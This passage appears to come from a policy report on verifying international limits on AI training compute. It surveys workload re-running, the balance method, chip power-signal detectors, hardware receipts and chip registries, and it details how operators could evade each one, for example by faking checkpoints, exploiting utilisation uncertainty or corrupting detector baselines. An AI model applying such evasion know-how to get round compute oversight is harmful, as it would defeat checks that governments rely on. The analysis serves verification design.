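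Securities law would still be poorly suited to enforcing a safety commitment. Investors would have to show that the error mattered to them, and some might have preferred the laboratory to spend less on safety research. A law that directly prohibited false compute reports would avoid that problem. It could also penalise auditors who signed a report without doing the checks, though auditors would then probably charge more and word their conclusions more narrowly.

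## Verifying compute limits between parties that do not trust each other

Rival states can't resolve doubts about a laboratory's records by asking its suppliers, its bank or a court for better ones, as an ordinary auditor can. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each government could pressure the laboratories, cloud companies and electricity suppliers in its own country, so the records an inspector compares could all be false in the same way. Inspection also exposes secrets, because an inspector checking a training run needs the code, the data and the model's parameters, which are what a rival state or company would most like to copy.

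*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks. The verifier has to establish that the declared work ran, that it followed the rules, that the known sites did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden site. A party could cheat through a gap in any one of these checks, so an agreement is about as strong as the weakest of them.

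### Declaring work and re-running it

Under this approach, the operator of a data centre declares each workload, including the code, the data and the versions of the model saved during training. The verifier picks random stretches of training between two saved versions, reruns them and checks that the result roughly matches the later version. Rerunning 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip site would occupy about 1,000 similar chips.

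Neither side would trust the other's computers for this, so Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the building, which might be only "match" or "no match". Their open tasks include building such clusters and detecting fakes. An operator may be able to construct saved versions of a model that pass the test without doing the training.

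An operator could also invent a false declaration of its work afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes preventing this with a gateway that records the time and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all data entering or leaving the site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those hashes. The design is still only schematic.

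### The balance method

Even if every declared workload is genuine, the site may have done something else as well. The verifier therefore works out how many chip-hours the declared work needed and subtracts them from the hours the chips were active. One of the versions that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

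Suppose the example laboratory's 100,000 H100s are all at one site. They provide 219 million GPU-hours in a quarter, and electricity meters show that they were active for 200 million. The laboratory declares 2.85 × 10^26 operations, and the re-run samples confirm them. At 40% utilisation, this work accounts for all 200 million hours.

But the verifier doesn't know that utilisation was 40%. If the laboratory had better software than it admitted, it could have finished the declared work early and used the remaining hours for a forbidden run. The verifier therefore has to assume the highest utilisation the laboratory could realistically have reached. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach about 50%.

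| Highest realistic utilisation | Hours explained | Hours left over | Operations that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 million | 0 | 0 |
| 41% | 195 million | 5 million | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 178 million | 22 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 160 million | 40 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |

For each percentage point of uncertainty about utilisation, the laboratory could hide 7.1 × 10^24 operations a quarter. Ten points would be enough to hide a training run almost twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. To enforce the proposed cap of 10^24 operations, the verifier would have to know utilisation to within about 0.14 percentage points. The meters would have to be similarly precise, because a run of that size takes only about 700,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of the site's GPU-hours for the quarter.

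The method can also make an honest laboratory look dishonest. If the laboratory really did reach only 40%, it cannot account for the 40 million hours in the last row. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the laboratory improve its efficiency, though they acknowledge that giving technology to a rival would be politically awkward.

Another version uses the chips' power use to estimate how many operations they performed. This avoids guessing utilisation, but the relationship between power and operations depends on the type of work, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. The parties would also have to limit recomputation, or the operator could use it to explain extra operations.

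### Checking the chips' electrical signals

A third version compares each chip's electrical pattern with the pattern its declared work should produce. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a small language model or training one. He then fitted a detector using only the recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), without any of the training recordings.

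The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training, and they often failed to detect training that was disguised in certain ways. Kimpson cites a test by Rahman and Tajdari in which one disguise reduced detection from 98% to 43%. In another test, by Gargiulo and Kulp, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second check that looked for each model update restored it to at least 98%.

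A different weakness of Kimpson's method is that the verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. Adding about 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training. An ordinary test would not have revealed the fault, because the detector still caught undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work.

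The results also fall far short of showing that the detector would work at a real site. The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 chip-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, and a verifier could look for alarms on thousands of chips at once. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector, or a site that declares some training, where the verifier would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

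A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what it could detect. Training makes power use rise and fall at a regular rate, about once a second in one example, while inference does not. But the site's power equipment suppresses some frequencies, and the signal disappears if the training rhythm is close to one of them.

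### Receipts from the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting operations inside the hardware, whereas the methods above all infer from outside what a chip did. The design, called flexHEG, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Whenever the chip sends out an intermediate result, the second processor attaches a receipt for the operations that produced it, signed with a secret key. The receipts link the finished model back to the random numbers it started from, and adding them up gives the total training compute. The system can then certify that the total is below a limit without revealing it.

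Results often travel back and forth between chips, so a single running total would count some operations twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip and updating it only when a higher count arrives. The table follows their example of two chips, A and B.

| Step | Single running total | Separate entries |
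|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 more | 3,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B returns the result to A | 5,000, because A adds its own 2,000 again | A: 2,000, B: 1,000, so 3,000 in total |

For a cluster of a million chips, each log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data that chips exchange. But the log misses work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic data.

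Data from outside is a bigger problem because a laboratory could train a model up to the limit, save it, and feed it into a "new" run as ordinary data, which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the data and register its hash, or that the system could refuse any data whose hash was less than three months old. They calculate that, with this delay and a limit of 10^26 operations per run, reaching 10^27 in stages would take at least 30 months. The system could freely admit small amounts of unexplained data, but it would have to keep a tally of them.

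The receipts are only as reliable as the enclosures, because an attacker who broke into one and extracted the chip's key could forge its receipts. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best enclosures available, though they can't estimate the cost per chip. They estimate that if manufacturers built the system into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older ones in frontier development. Replacing the network cards of existing servers would be quicker, but large cloud companies already use their own custom cards and would find the change expensive.

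### Declared sites and chip registries

None of this covers chips at a site the verifier doesn't know about. A thousand hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a month. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch larger runs, which use thousands of chips for several months.

The parties to an agreement would therefore begin by declaring every large site, and inspectors could visit these sites to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed access. To find undeclared sites, they would rather track chips than search for buildings, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while an operator can hide a building or spread training across many small ones. They warn that an operator could combine sites with as few as 5,000 chips each for a large training run.

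A chip registry would record each chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could check it by asking to see a random sample of registered chips. If 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a registry of a million chips, however, that 1% would be 10,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 operations in three days. The registry would also have to include chips sold before it began, and each chip would need an identity that its owner couldn't copy onto another chip.

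People may be harder to hide than chips. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for Gemini. Anyone on a project that large might report a violation, especially if the agreement offered rewards and regular private meetings with the verifier. However, a state could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and this will get easier as AI systems do more of the research.

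### What exists so far

| Method | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared sites | Possible now, with access | Hidden sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | In use in other fields, such as finance | Small, loyal teams |
| Re-running declared work | Research methods, but no agreed trusted cluster | Faked training |
| Balance method | Proposed | Uncertain utilisation |
| Electrical signals of a chip | Tested on single chips in 2026 | Corrupted recordings, large sites |
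| Hashing a site's traffic | Schematic design in 2026 | Hidden sites |
| Hardware receipts | Proposed, though some of the parts exist | Attacks by states, outside data |
| International chip registry | Proposed | Chips already sold |

Confidential computing is the most advanced of the existing parts. This feature of some recent AI chips lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack the current versions, citing 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related security features from Intel and AMD.

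### Assurance and secrecy

Arms control has long faced the problem that an inspector who sees more can give stronger assurance but also learns more secrets. Petrie and colleagues warn that checking AI development with current methods could compromise national security, and could intensify a race by passing technology between competitors. This problem is more serious for AI than for missiles because an inspector could copy an entire model as a set of files.

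Trusted clusters and flexHEG are meant to avoid this trade-off, since only a verdict would leave the building or the enclosure. The equipment could contain spyware, so both sides would have to examine the designs and take apart random samples. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. That makes an early agreement more feasible, but governments would have to expose more under it than they would once the technology was ready.

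Governments could also accept less assurance. Petrie and colleagues argue that a method which states don't fully trust can still add some confidence alongside other signals. They also describe a simple model of when an agreement would hold. The states would have to catch a violation early enough that the cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning the race. They would also have to believe that an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that winning was worth less than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, these numbers are close to the point where cheating stops paying:

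0.75 × 0.90 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement

On this reasoning, verification only has to catch a violation before it becomes decisive. Whether it can depends on how high the limit is. If utilisation is uncertain by ten percentage points, the 100,000-chip site could hide a run of 10^24 operations in little more than a day, but hiding one of 10^27 would take three and a half years. Ten such sites working together could hide the larger run in just over four months. The balance method could therefore give useful warning of a very large run while total capacity is limited, but it could never enforce a low cap.

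A weak warning system also needs rules for what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks on a few systems, and finally a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. The operator would then have to reveal its most sensitive information only if less intrusive checks had not settled the matter. The absence of an alarm would not prove compliance, because an operator might have corrupted the recordings, as Kimpson did in his test.
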